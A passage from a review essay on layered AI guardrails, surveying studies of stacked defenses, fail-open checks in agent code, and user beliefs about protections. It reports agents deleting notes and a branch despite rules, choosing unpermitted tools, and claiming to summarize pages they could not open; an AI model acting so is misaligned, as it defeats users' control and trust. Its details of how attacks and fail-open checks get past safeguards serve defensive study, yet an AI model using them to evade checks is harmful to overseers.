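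Once repaired, the stack caused no detectable loss of accuracy on ordinary conversations. It used 4.5% more tokens, the sum of what its two model-based defenses added separately. These results are better than those of the other studies, but the stack's defenses had few chances to interfere. Two never blocked anything, and a third blocked only 9 of 2,250 messages. Bhowmik included no attacks, so the study can't show how the stack behaves when its layers act often.

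A guardrail can also do damage that accuracy scores don't show. Used alone, the memory checker withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, only 2 contained anything that justified withholding them. Accuracy held up mostly because the agent could usually answer without the missing memory.

### The same stack around different models

Some guardrails may also work better with one model than with another. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) put teams of five AI agents in charge of a simulated nuclear power plant. An attacker sent each team a series of messages and adapted them to the team's responses. An attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the core, so the result didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

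The researchers compared teams of five agents with and without a stack of ten guardrails, which included permission rules, a two-person check and a lock on certain alarms. When GPT-5.4-mini ran all five agents, the stack reduced the attack success rate from 27.1% to 20.2%. When Claude Haiku 4.5 ran them, the rate was higher with the stack, at 38.5% compared with 36.4% without it.

The rise is weak evidence that the stack did harm, and the safer conclusion is that it gave Claude Haiku no detectable protection. Each percentage comes from about 287 sessions, and chance could easily produce a difference of 2.1 points. Even the drop for GPT-5.4-mini is only borderline significant. The effect also varied across four combinations of plant conditions and advisers. The stack helped GPT-5.4-mini in three and hurt it in one. It helped Claude Haiku in one, hurt it in two and made no difference in the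 fourth. Lee and colleagues also generated new attacks for each model, so one model may have faced harder attacks than the other.

The differences were larger for one layer, a safety adviser, which is another AI agent on the team and runs on the same model as the rest. With the ten guardrails on and the plant running normally, adding the adviser cut the attack success rate from 20.8% to 1.4% for the GPT-5.4-mini team but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% for the Claude Haiku team. In the logs, the Claude-based adviser approved many of the attacker's requests that the GPT-based adviser rejected. Each percentage comes from only 72 sessions, and Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the test before relying on the largest differences.

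Lee and colleagues suggest why the rest of the stack might depend on the model. Many of the stack's guardrails respond only to structured output, such as a formal request for an action, and Claude Haiku may have expressed more of its harmful steps in ordinary prose. If so, the retailer could lose coverage by changing the model behind its refund agent, even if nobody touched the guardrails. But the researchers didn't test this explanation separately.

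### Why the results differ

Some tests of stacks are more encouraging. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defenses against 19 published attacks on chatbots. No single defense was best everywhere, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of usefulness. The studies differ in several ways that could explain why their results differ.

| Study | What it stacked | Attacker | Main models protected |
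|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | Rules and judges that screen actions | None adapting | None; the actions were written in advance |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Seven safeguards around a chatbot | Adapted to each stack | Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B |
| Chen and colleagues | Defenses against prompt injection | Mostly fixed, with some adapted attacks | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Lee and colleagues | Ten guardrails around a team of agents | Adapted during each session | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
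| Bhowmik | Four memory defenses | None | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Luo and Han | Filters and prompt changes around a chatbot | Published attacks, one message each | Vicuna, GPT-3.5 |

Yang's rule layer and judge came close to the multiplied prediction, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's pairs did no better than the stronger safeguard in each pair. One likely reason is that the actions in Yang's test could not change in response to the layers, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker kept searching until it got past both safeguards or ran out of tries.

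The layers differed too. Yang's rule layer involves no language model. Most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards either depend on the chat model in some way or, like the two text filters, stopped almost nothing from their main attacker. None of their safeguards was a deterministic limit on actions, such as the retailer's $500 rule, so their results are weak evidence about whether adding such a limit to a judge would help.

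Yang's design also prevents the layers from interfering with each other, because each layer judged the original action separately and Yang combined the verdicts afterwards. In the stacks that Chen and colleagues built, one defense could change the text that the next one read. This suggests that layers that only approve or reject are safer to combine than layers that rewrite text, although no study here compares the two directly.

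The poor results of Chen and colleagues' worst stack are easier to reconcile with the good results of Luo and Han's stacks. Luo and Han discarded defenses and combinations that made the chatbot much less useful before measuring how well the rest stopped attacks. Chen and colleagues deliberately included a wide range of combinations, good and bad, and their best pair also gave strong protection with little downside. A chatbot's answers are also less fragile than an agent's tasks, in which one altered file name can make a tool call fail.

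The studies seem to disagree most directly about whether different models fail on the same cases. Yang found that the failures of judges from different companies overlapped heavily. But when Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against four models from different developers, 50 sessions defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. They say the models' failures barely overlapped, and suggest that a panel of different models that must all approve an action could in principle have blocked all of these attacks.

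In this data, the four models' failures overlapped slightly more than chance would produce. Each model failed in between 8.7% and 12.1% of sessions. If those failures were independent, at least one model would fail in about 55 sessions, and two or more would fail in about 9. The actual numbers were 50 and 13. No session had all four models fail, but with failure rates this low, we would expect the same if the failures were independent.

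The overlap is still much smaller than among Yang's judges, perhaps because the tasks differed. Yang's judges each gave one verdict on the same short text. In the power plant, the outcome depended on a long series of decisions by five agents, and a small change early on could alter it. Lee and colleagues ran each model only once on each session, so we don't know whether a model would fail on the same sessions twice. If a model often fails on different sessions each time, two copies of it would also appear to have different weaknesses, and the retailer would gain less than it expected by paying for four different models.

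## Field studies of how protections are configured

In the tests described so far, researchers installed the guardrails themselves and usually noticed when one didn't work. Nobody checks most applications that closely. To find out how ordinary teams set up their protections, researchers collect real configurations and source code in bulk and inspect them.

Developers misread what web security protections guarantee long before language models had guardrails. These older protections are easier to study because they are deterministic, so a researcher can often tell from a configuration alone whether it would stop an attack.

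### A browser defense that protected few sites

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script to run inside somebody else's web page. The usual protection is to clean up whatever visitors type before showing it on a page. Content Security Policy, or CSP, adds a second layer in case a programmer forgets to do that somewhere. The site sends the browser rules with each page, including which scripts may run, and the browser blocks any others.

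In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and two colleagues, all at Google, measured how well Content Security Policy worked in practice. They searched Google's index of roughly 100 billion pages and found 1,680,867 hosts with a policy. Many of the policies were identical. Only 26,011 were distinct, and an attacker could bypass 94.72% of those. Counted by host, 99.34% had a policy that gave no benefit against cross-site scripting, leaving about 11,000 hosts that got any benefit.

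About 91% of the policies removed the protection outright by allowing scripts written directly into the page or scripts from any outside host. One setting that does this is called "unsafe-inline". People may have chosen it because a site that writes scripts into its pages often has to restructure those pages before a strict policy will work. At least half of the stricter policies also failed, because of smaller mistakes or because they trusted a domain that also hosted something an attacker could use. Fourteen of the 15 domains that sites most often trusted for scripts had this problem.

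Among the policies that tried to restrict scripts, 94.68% were ineffective. The use of CSP for other purposes, such as stopping another site from displaying a page inside its own, therefore explains little of the overall lack of script protection.

Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody can maintain a safe list of trusted domains for a complex application. They proposed that the site instead attach an unguessable, single-use code to each of its own scripts, and that the browser run only scripts that carry the code. The site's owners then don't have to judge whether everything on another company's domain is harmless.

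In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues later used the Internet Archive to trace the policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains, and found that site operators had long struggled to deploy CSP. They also found that a list of trusted domains can look secure and still fail because one domain is misspelled or its registration has expired. When a registration expires, a policy can stop protecting a site even though nobody has edited it.

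### Encrypted connections to the wrong party

Encryption is of little use unless a program verifies which server it is connected to. The server presents a certificate, and the program has to check that a trusted authority issued it and that it names the right server. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) tested whether software other than web browsers did this. The researchers presented programs with certificates that should have failed the check, including a genuine one issued to another domain, AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us.

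Many programs accepted these certificates and sent confidential data anyway, including the Chase banking app for Android, libraries from Amazon and PayPal that online shops used to send payment details, and shopping-cart software such as ZenCart and PrestaShop. A retailer using one of these products could have sent its customers' card numbers to a thief even though it had encrypted them.

The evidence about each program is strong because the researchers confirmed every flaw by experiment. But they did not draw a random sample, so we can't infer what share of all software had such flaws.

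### Careless developers or confusing interfaces

Georgiev and colleagues mainly blamed the interfaces of the encryption libraries. The libraries mostly worked, but they gave developers a confusing array of options. For example, Amazon's payment library for the programming language PHP used cURL, a data transfer tool with an option for checking the server's name. Amazon's developers set the option to "true", but it takes a number, and a proper check requires 2. "True" became 1, which turned the check off. The default was already 2, so Amazon's customers would have been safer if the developers had left the setting alone. PayPal's developers introduced the same bug while updating an earlier version that was also broken.

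The study called cURL's interface "almost perversely bad". Stenberg (2012), who works on cURL, replied in a mailing-list post that, as far as he could tell, this verdict rested on that single option. Edge (2012), reporting for the news site LWN, accepted that poor interfaces led developers to make mistakes, but added that the application developers should have run such tests themselves and clearly hadn't. Georgiev and colleagues agree that proper testing during development would have caught most of the flaws.

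The cURL case suggests that the interface was to blame. Developers at two companies set a verification option to "true", evidently trying to turn verification on. If carelessness were the whole explanation, their mistakes would probably differ more. OpenAI's "Fail-Safe Mode", which lets traffic through when a guardrail breaks, could similarly mislead a careful developer.

But interfaces don't explain everything. Georgiev and colleagues also saw many cases where developers deliberately turned the check off while still assuring users that the connection was encrypted. And "unsafe-inline" isn't a confusing name, so a better one probably wouldn't have helped a team that had decided rewriting its pages was too much work.

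Better names and safer defaults help developers who misunderstand a setting. Developers who find the safe setting too burdensome need a less burdensome safe option, which the single-use codes for scripts were partly meant to provide. Both groups would benefit from a test that fails when the protection is off.

### Controls in agent projects

Field studies of AI applications are much newer, with the main ones dating from 2026, and they have found many controls. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects on GitHub. Each project had at least 100 stars and let a model take some kind of action. Reviewers read the documentation, code, settings and tests and recorded what an agent could do and which controls were present.

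| What the agent can reach | Projects | Control | Share of those projects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands on the computer | 148 | Approval or authorization | 92.6% |
| Commands on the computer | 148 | Sandbox or other isolation | 69.6% |
| Files | 153 | Sandbox or other isolation | 69.9% |
| Passwords and keys | 155 | Secret storage or redaction | 63.9% |
| Tools added by extensions | 144 | Explicit registration | 72.9% |
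| Browser sessions | 119 | Limits on sites and data | 73.1% |

The reviewers counted a project as having a control if they found it anywhere in the repository, though the control may cover only some of the ways to reach the same action. In 152 of the 157 projects, an agent had several overlapping routes to similar powers. In 123, the reviewers found a possible path to an action through one mode, such as an automatic mode, when the action was checked in another. Suppose the retailer's employees approve large refunds that customers request in the chat window, but an overnight job calls the refund tool directly. The retailer would count as having an approval step even though the overnight refunds would go through without approval.

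Far fewer projects tested their controls than had them. Ordinary software tests appeared in 137 projects and tests related to safety or security in 95, but only 8 projects had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. The reviewers found 45 projects in which untrusted material, such as a web page or file, might influence a later action, and 44 of these (97.8%) had no tests for such attacks.

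Dai and colleagues describe the risky paths as situations that need review, not as confirmed flaws. They didn't measure how often independent reviewers would have assigned the same labels, so small differences between the percentages mean little. They also couldn't see protections outside the repositories, such as filters run by a model provider. The shortage of attack tests is too large for these problems to fully explain, although some teams may keep such tests private.

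### Checks of form and checks of meaning

The presence of a control is weak evidence that it is adequate. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between presence and adequacy in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, a study of 40 popular open-source agent systems, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They examined 496 places where a program calls a model and uses its reply. Nearly half of the outputs (48%) could decide what the program did next or run as code, and 73% of those took effect before anyone saw them.

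Each call has a contract, the researchers' term for the conditions that must hold before the call, in the request and after the reply. For the retailer's refund agent, the customer must be logged in before the call, and the prompt must state the refund policy. After the reply, the program should check that the model chose a tool it was offered, that the amount is allowed, and that the order belongs to the customer.

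A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so the researchers needed an independent account of what each call required. They used four AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. The first read the code and described what the call was for, without describing the existing checks.
2. The second saw only that description and listed the conditions the program ought to enforce.
3. The third saw only the code and listed the conditions the program did enforce.
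4. The fourth compared the two lists.

Three of the authors then reviewed the output, with 17,428 separate judgments and close agreement.

In 82% of the places, code checked something both before and after the call. But 63% of the 2,699 expected conditions were not fully met. Most often (39% of all conditions), the program checked the right property for only some values or on only some paths. Another 15% had no matching check, and 4% had one that came too late or was too weak. In the remaining 5%, the program permitted behavior that the condition ruled out. Only 26 of the 492 places with conditions to assess (5.3%) met all their conditions.

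The 63% figure is more informative than the 5.3%, which makes the situation sound worse than it is because a place fails if even one condition is unmet. The median task had four conditions. If each had a 37% chance of being met, independently of the others, only about 2% of such tasks would meet all four.

Programs did worst at checking replies, even though nearly all of those checks were in code. There was a gap in 72% of the conditions on replies. Code often checked a reply's form, such as whether it parsed, but not whether its content was acceptable. The retailer's program might likewise confirm that a proposed refund has an order number and an amount, then pay it without checking whose order it is.

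Developers usually did not give extra protection to calls that could steer the program, where it mattered most. In 18 of the 23 systems that allowed a fair comparison, these calls were no better protected than other calls.

### Checks that approve when they fail

Weng and colleagues found 146 gaps, spread over 30 of the 40 systems, in which a program carried on after a bad reply or an error. One was in a safety check, Gemini CLI's optional policy check, in which a model decides whether a proposed tool call is acceptable and answers "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". The program allows the call in five of the six ways the check can end, including when the request fails and when the answer is empty or unreadable.

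In Gemini CLI, the policy check turns every error from a checker into an ordinary approval. Two later guards would fail closed if a checker reported an error, but no error ever reaches them. A developer reading only those guards would reasonably conclude that the system fails closed.

STORM, a program that writes long articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or "No." The code rejects the topic only if the answer starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the model answers with a lowercase "no" or words its refusal differently.

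In Skyvern, which operates web browsers, the policy engine denied a forbidden click in every run, but the code that carries out clicks never read the decision.

### Rules that only the model reads

In these systems, 67% of the conditions that developers placed in the prompt had no code to check them, so they were only requests to the model. Code can't check some of these conditions, such as an instruction to reason carefully. But 268 were simple rules about form that code could have checked, such as the maximum length of a list.

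Developers who use coding agents also write rules in configuration files, which the agent reads at the start of each session. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) collected 6,145 of these files from 10,008 public repositories, along with 24,436 build workflows, the scripts that automatically test and publish code. Only 31 of the agent files, or 0.5%, declared explicit permissions, compared with 33% of the build workflows.

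This comparison is weak evidence that coding agents run without limits. Build workflows have a standard way to declare permissions and agent files don't, so Madatha's program may have missed some declarations. Madatha calls the figure only indicative. A team can also restrict an agent elsewhere, for example with a sandbox. Madatha works for an IT services company and uses the results to argue for a tool of his own design. Even when an agent file declares permissions, several coding tools do little or nothing to enforce them, according to Madatha.

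Madatha's main finding is that 10.1% of configuration files are exact copies of files in independent repositories. This figure covers both agent rules and build workflows, and about 80% of the files are build workflows, so we can't infer from it how often people copy agent rules.

Written rules can also be broken from the start. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, looked at instruction files for coding agents in 3,346 open-source projects. They found 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts, and turned each into an automatic check. Human reviewers confirmed that 33 of the rules (18%) were already broken when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. For example, one file forbids a library in business code that used it in 107 places.

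The true share is probably higher, since the automatic check missed a violation in 5 of 40 rules that had seemed intact. In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. In some files, the team explains that it is phasing something out. Other files contain no such explanation, so a new employee could easily mistake a goal for a description of the existing code.

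The 18% figure shows why a rule in an instruction file is poor evidence that anything enforces the rule. It doesn't estimate how many guardrails are broken, because the rules it covers concern code structure, not safety. If the retailer's prompt states that every refund needs a delivery record, an auditor still has to check whether refunds without one go through.

### How many gaps matter

A missing check does harm only if a bad value can reach something that acts on it. Weng and colleagues traced all 1,697 gaps through the code to see where this could happen. They ruled out 83%, for example because a later check stopped the bad value or because nothing important used it. The remaining 290 were technically exploitable, but enforcing the missing condition would have blocked or narrowed the dangerous path in only 114 of them.

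Those 114 gaps came from 60 underlying faults, 9 of which the researchers rated critical. They triggered 38 of the 60, nearly all with a real model. Some faults needed no attacker to trigger them. For example, JARVIS, an assistant that assigns work to other models, chose a tool outside the permitted set in all five runs because its model made up identifiers that happened to exist elsewhere in the catalog.

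Most gaps were harmless and a minority were serious, so a team that tried to close all of them would spend most of its time on harmless ones. The retailer would do better to start with the refund tool and work backward to everything that can influence it.

Small code changes stopped the original exploit for all 38 faults and blocked 23 completely. The researchers also tried marking outside text as untrusted in the prompt for three faults, with mixed results. This removed the effect in one case and made no difference in another, while the third had shown no effect to begin with.

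Published security advisories also help show which faults matter, because they describe flaws that somebody found and reported. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned software related to language models. They found no new type of coding error specific to language models, only old ones, such as letting outside input become part of a command.

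They then labeled a random sample of 100 advisories by hand, allowing several labels for each:

- 44 involved risks from outside components, such as software packages
- 20 involved excessive agency, meaning that the model had more power or freedom than it should have had
- 18 involved prompt injection
- 12 involved improper output handling, meaning that the program used a model's output without proper checks

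Ten of the 18 prompt-injection cases also involved excessive agency, and ten involved improper output handling. In these cases, a check on the model's output or a limit on what it could do might have prevented the damage even after the injection succeeded.

Advisories don't show how common these problems are in working applications. They cover only published flaws, and most describe faults in the software itself, which can occur even when a user has configured it correctly.

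### What code reveals about its authors

Source code can prove that a check is missing, comes too late or approves on error, but it usually can't show why, because an oversight and a deliberate choice can produce the same code. The developer of Gemini CLI's policy check may have overlooked the error case, or decided that users of an optional feature would rather keep working. Skyvern's unread denials might come from a forgotten line of code or a deliberate detect-only mode.

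STORM rejects the topic if its call to the model crashes, so its developers apparently considered failure and chose the cautious response. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that approving strange answers was an oversight rather than a decision.

Notes and documentation can be more informative than the code. Khoj, a personal assistant, has a web-reading feature that can reach internal addresses. In the note accompanying the change, the author warned that the feature must stay off unless the system has a single user, so they evidently knew about the risk. But an administrator can switch it on for everybody, and the code doesn't show whether an administrator who does so has read the warning.

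The documentation for Codewhale, a coding agent, calls a feature "sandboxed", but the program runs code from the model's replies without a sandbox or approval. In tests, the model declined a malicious request and mentioned the marker that introduces runnable code. Codewhale then ran two fragments of the refusal as a program. A user who read the documentation would have good reason to expect a sandbox. We don't know how many users read it, or what the person who wrote it believed.

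The field studies are of limited use in the dispute over blame. They show that the same faults recur across many projects, which suggests causes beyond a few careless individuals. Those causes could include confusing interfaces, copied code, time pressure or a shared misunderstanding, and researchers have to ask developers to find out which ones apply.

### What carries over to statistical guardrails

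Most lessons from web security apply directly to an LLM judge because the code around the judge is ordinary code. That code determines which requests reach the judge, whether the program acts on the verdict, and what happens when the judge returns nothing. The retailer can test all of this without knowing how accurate the judge is. An engineer can replace the judge with a stub that always returns "deny" and see whether any refund still goes through, then do the same with a stub that always crashes.

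Weichselbaum and colleagues could assess CSP policies from their text, but nobody can work out a judge's miss rate from its instructions. A scan of a thousand repositories could show how many have a judge and how many ignore its verdict, but not how many of the judges are accurate.

The remedy for CSP also only partly carries over. Single-use codes work because a site knows which scripts are its own and the browser reliably blocks the rest. The retailer can do something similar with facts its own software controls, such as by taking the customer's identity from the login instead of the model's tool call. But it can't rely on the model to ignore instructions in a receipt, which may be why the labels in Weng and colleagues' tests worked unevenly.

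Weng and colleagues patched 38 faults, but some risk remained in 15 of them. In some cases, deciding what to block required a judgment about meaning that simple code can't make. In others, the program lacked a real sandbox or other infrastructure.

All of the AI studies here used public repositories, many of them for coding agents. The retailer's private customer-service code might be better or worse. The studies also don't show how many companies leave the default settings of commercial guardrail products unchanged, because many of those settings are stored in a cloud account rather than in the code.

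A code scan can miss a protection that comes from the model itself. Of the 22 faults that Weng and colleagues failed to trigger, 15 stayed harmless because the model or the service running it would not produce the bad value. A more compliant model could make those faults exploitable.

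## What developers and users believe about protections

No published study appears to have asked developers what their AI guardrails guarantee and compared the answers with what the guardrails do. Such a study wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could show developers OpenAI's "Fail-Safe Mode" setting, ask what happens to a request when a guardrail check crashes, and count how many wrongly answer that the library blocks it.

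Existing research offers only indirect evidence of what developers and users believe about protections, because it covers related questions, such as which risks developers worry about, how they handle an agent's requests for permission, and how the public interprets product names. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), for example, reports interviews with 35 IBM developers about their awareness of risks in their own agent products and their ability to address them. But a developer can understand a risk well and still be wrong about what a particular filter does to reduce it.

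### What people thought was protecting them

Yan's *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) comes closest to directly studying what users believe about protections. It examines public complaints from users of the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Yan screened 106 reports and reconstructed 30 episodes in which events differed from what the user expected, then compared what each user had relied on with what the software enforced.

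| What was wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it | 17 | Safety rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one particular tool |
| The user treated a written instruction as if software enforced it | 5 | A user asked to see a list before any deletion, and the agent deleted thousands of notes |
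| The user didn't know that the agent or tool could do something | 5 | The user's sign-in email address ended up in the records of code changes |
| The user understood the control correctly, but it failed | 3 | An agent deleted a branch of a project despite a rule against it |

In the last example, the user had done everything right. The tool listed 14 active rules against dangerous commands, but the agent still deleted the branch twice. Such cases were rare, and far more often people were wrong about what their protections covered. One user turned on a "demo mode" meant for screen sharing, and it silently disabled the project's permission rules for three days while the tool's diagnostic reported no problem.

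These counts can't show how common such misreadings are. Yan chose well-documented episodes in which something had already gone wrong, and one person classified them all. None of the reports described someone noticing a problem before the agent acted, but the selection almost guarantees this, because people seldom report accidents they prevented. The study is better evidence about who can make these mistakes. Most of the users were experienced developers, and several could read the agent's source code. Some later switched from written rules to something they could inspect, such as a small program that checks every write before it happens.

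For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of those surveyed, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behave, but 63% also doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed, so at least 41 people must have given both answers. One interview suggests how this is possible, as the participant understood the agent's output and "only observable things", but not what happened underneath. That kind of understanding helps little with a guardrail, which can be off without any visible sign.

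Users' messages also show mistaken beliefs about what an assistant can do. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched 11,429 conversations about Python that a public chat service recorded in 2023 and 2024. The assistant could only read and write text. The researchers used language models to find likely misconceptions and checked 754 of these cases by hand. In 450 of them, the user seemed to assume an ability that the assistant lacked. Users expected it to open a web page or use another online source in 221 conversations, and to run code in 84.

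The second mistake matters more for guardrails. Someone who asks an assistant to run a program and test it may wrongly believe that a test took place. Users also couldn't count on the assistant to correct them. It explicitly said it couldn't do what the user wanted in only about a quarter of the conversations about web access, and in some replies it summarized pages it couldn't open.

Many current assistants can browse and run code, so these mistakes are dated. Some users may have been experimenting, and the service was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues can't tell how many were professional developers. But assistants with different abilities still have similar chat windows, and a claim in a reply that a check ran is poor evidence that it did.

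### Safeguards recommended and safeguards used

People can know which protection they should have without having it. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reports interviews with 25 people at 17 organizations who monitor for cyberattacks or manage and test that work. Each participant sketched an ideal workflow that used a language model, then suggested safeguards against five risks, including fabricated answers and over-reliance.

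The gap between what participants recommended and what they did was clearest for retrieval, which nearly all of them named but only one used. Participants also recommended training models further on their own data, but none had done it. Almost all thought running models on their own machines would easily prevent data leaks, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services. One security chief described employees who forwarded company data to private email accounts so they could paste it into ChatGPT.

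Participants described using other safeguards, including manual checks of a model's output by experienced colleagues and separate servers for each customer's data. These build on habits that security teams had before language models, whereas further training takes data and expertise that many of those teams lacked. So the gap probably has more to do with resources than with false beliefs, and participants gave no sign in the interviews of thinking that the missing safeguards were in place. The danger is that other people will think so, such as a manager at the retailer who hears an engineer explain how retrieval prevents invented refund terms and could easily assume that the refund agent uses retrieval.

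Developers also mean different things by "AI safety". In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) analyzed interviews with 16 people who build software on existing AI models, surveyed 86 more, and compared their concerns with 874 recorded incidents. When asked an open question about AI safety, one interviewee took it to mean avoiding offensive answers and answers that conflict with local law. Another listed attempts to bypass the model's rules, racist output, fabricated information and serious bugs in code copied from a model. A third thought first of privacy. Thirteen of the 16 raised harmful, biased or inappropriate output at some point, eight raised data leaks and eight raised reliability.

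(The answers are concrete partly because the interviewer steered people back when they drifted to topics such as superintelligence.)

If a retailer bought a "safety filter", one engineer might expect it to stop abusive language, another to catch invented refund terms, and a third to keep addresses private. All three could approve the purchase without noticing that they expected different things.

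Eight of the 16 participants relied on companies to follow good practice in preventing failures, and seven filtered the model's input or output. Relying on companies may be sensible, but it doesn't establish whose filter covers which traffic. Developers in the survey gave their lowest concern rating to irresponsible or unintended use, which includes relying too much on a model's output. Such use played a part in 31% of the recorded incidents. The rating is weak evidence of neglect, because it was 4.21 out of 5 and the highest rating for any concern was only 4.56.

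### What names and explanations convey

A system's name can suggest a guarantee before anyone reads the documentation. *What's in a Name?* (Teoh, 2020) tested this with the names of five driver-assistance systems, all of which help with steering and speed but require the driver to stay attentive. In a telephone survey of about 2,000 American drivers, each driver heard two of the names, chosen at random, without the car's brand or any description. The interviewer asked which activities would be safe while using those systems.

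Forty-eight percent of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system called "Autopilot". No other name exceeded 33%. About 6% thought they could safely take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with about 3% for the other systems. Cadillac's "Super Cruise" was the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving, on certain highways, but most drivers evidently didn't infer this from its name. The word "Autopilot" may not account for the whole difference, because many people would have recognized it as Tesla's and may have answered from what they had heard about the cars.

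Explaining a protection to users may not help them understand it much better. In *Your Secrets Are Safe*, Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) studied private browsing, a mode in which a web browser doesn't keep a record of the user's browsing on the device. They showed each of 460 people one of 13 explanations of the mode. Twelve came from the desktop and mobile versions of six popular browsers, and one was a control. Participants then judged what would happen in 20 situations.

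In private browsing mode, 56% of participants believed that a search history would not be saved even if the user had logged in to a Google account. About 40% thought websites couldn't estimate the user's location, and 27% thought the mode gave extra protection against viruses. The browsers' explanations failed to correct most of the misconceptions tested. Participants who saw certain explanations made more mistakes on particular points, such as whether an employer or internet provider could still track the user.

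Both studies tested the public. Developers know more about how software fails, and they can switch a setting on to see what it does, which is safer than testing a driving feature on the road. But a developer configures many settings in an afternoon, often under names that no colleague has explained. Those who set cURL's verification option to "true" were professionals, as were most of the people in Yan's episodes. The percentages therefore shouldn't carry over to developers, but developers probably also fill in what a name leaves out, and a short explanation probably corrects only some of what they assume.

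A rule of "never" can still let through some of the tools it should block, which users who choose it would not expect. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) presents a program that lets users set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for a whole category of actions, such as deleting things or spending money. A language model decides which tools belong in which category. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. When the program also referred uncertain cases to the user, 11% still got through.

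### How closely people read what they approve

A human approval step guarantees little if the human doesn't read the request. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true figures may well be worse.

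Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking closely, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The retailer therefore can't assume that its strictest code reviewer will be strict about approving an agent's actions.

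Developers who knew of dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Heavy users probably hear of more incidents and also face more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that warnings alone are a weak remedy, though it doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes anyone careless. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive kinds of action without close review.

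A quick approval also doesn't reliably show what a developer believes. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling, and note that people may rely on a system to save time. A developer who approves a command unread may think it is safe, expect the sandbox to contain it, know how to undo it, or want to finish work. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show which of these explanations applies, and most of the requests may have deserved approval.

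### Whether protection makes people careless

Sagan's argument that people take more risk when they feel protected is plausible for software, but the evidence is mixed. The best-known experiment tested the effect of coding help rather than protection. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure, according to Wu and colleagues' summary.

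*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) reported a contrary result. In the study, 58 students wrote a program in C, some with an AI assistant. The assisted group's rate of critical security bugs was at most 10% higher than the other group's, which the researchers considered a small effect. The tasks in the two studies differed, and this result concerns the code rather than the students' beliefs about it, so it doesn't refute the finding about confidence. Both studies used models that are now very old, and the security of the code would probably be different today.

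Newer interviews show mixed results. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) sorts developers' accounts of working with coding assistants into categories that include greater security awareness, less awareness and no change. One developer said of the assistant, "It should know about these things better than me."

Sandboxes are a better test case because they are real protections. Three of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention to permission requests when the agent ran in a controlled environment. In the survey, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission there, and 55% said the same about safeguards that limited risky actions. This is reasonable if the sandbox works, since the same command can then do less damage. It is a mistake if the sandbox is off or the command can reach something outside it, and people who believe they are protected have less reason to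 check.

The survey by Wu and colleagues offers some evidence against the idea that safeguards make developers bolder. If they did, developers who used more safeguards might be expected to give their agents more freedom. The researchers compared 110 combinations of safeguard and type of work and found no significant link in any of them. But cautious developers may both install more safeguards and allow less freedom, which could hide any boldness the safeguards cause. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the two effects.

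Yan ran an experiment with 113 Americans from outside the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the person. The third group first set their own rules for four categories of action.

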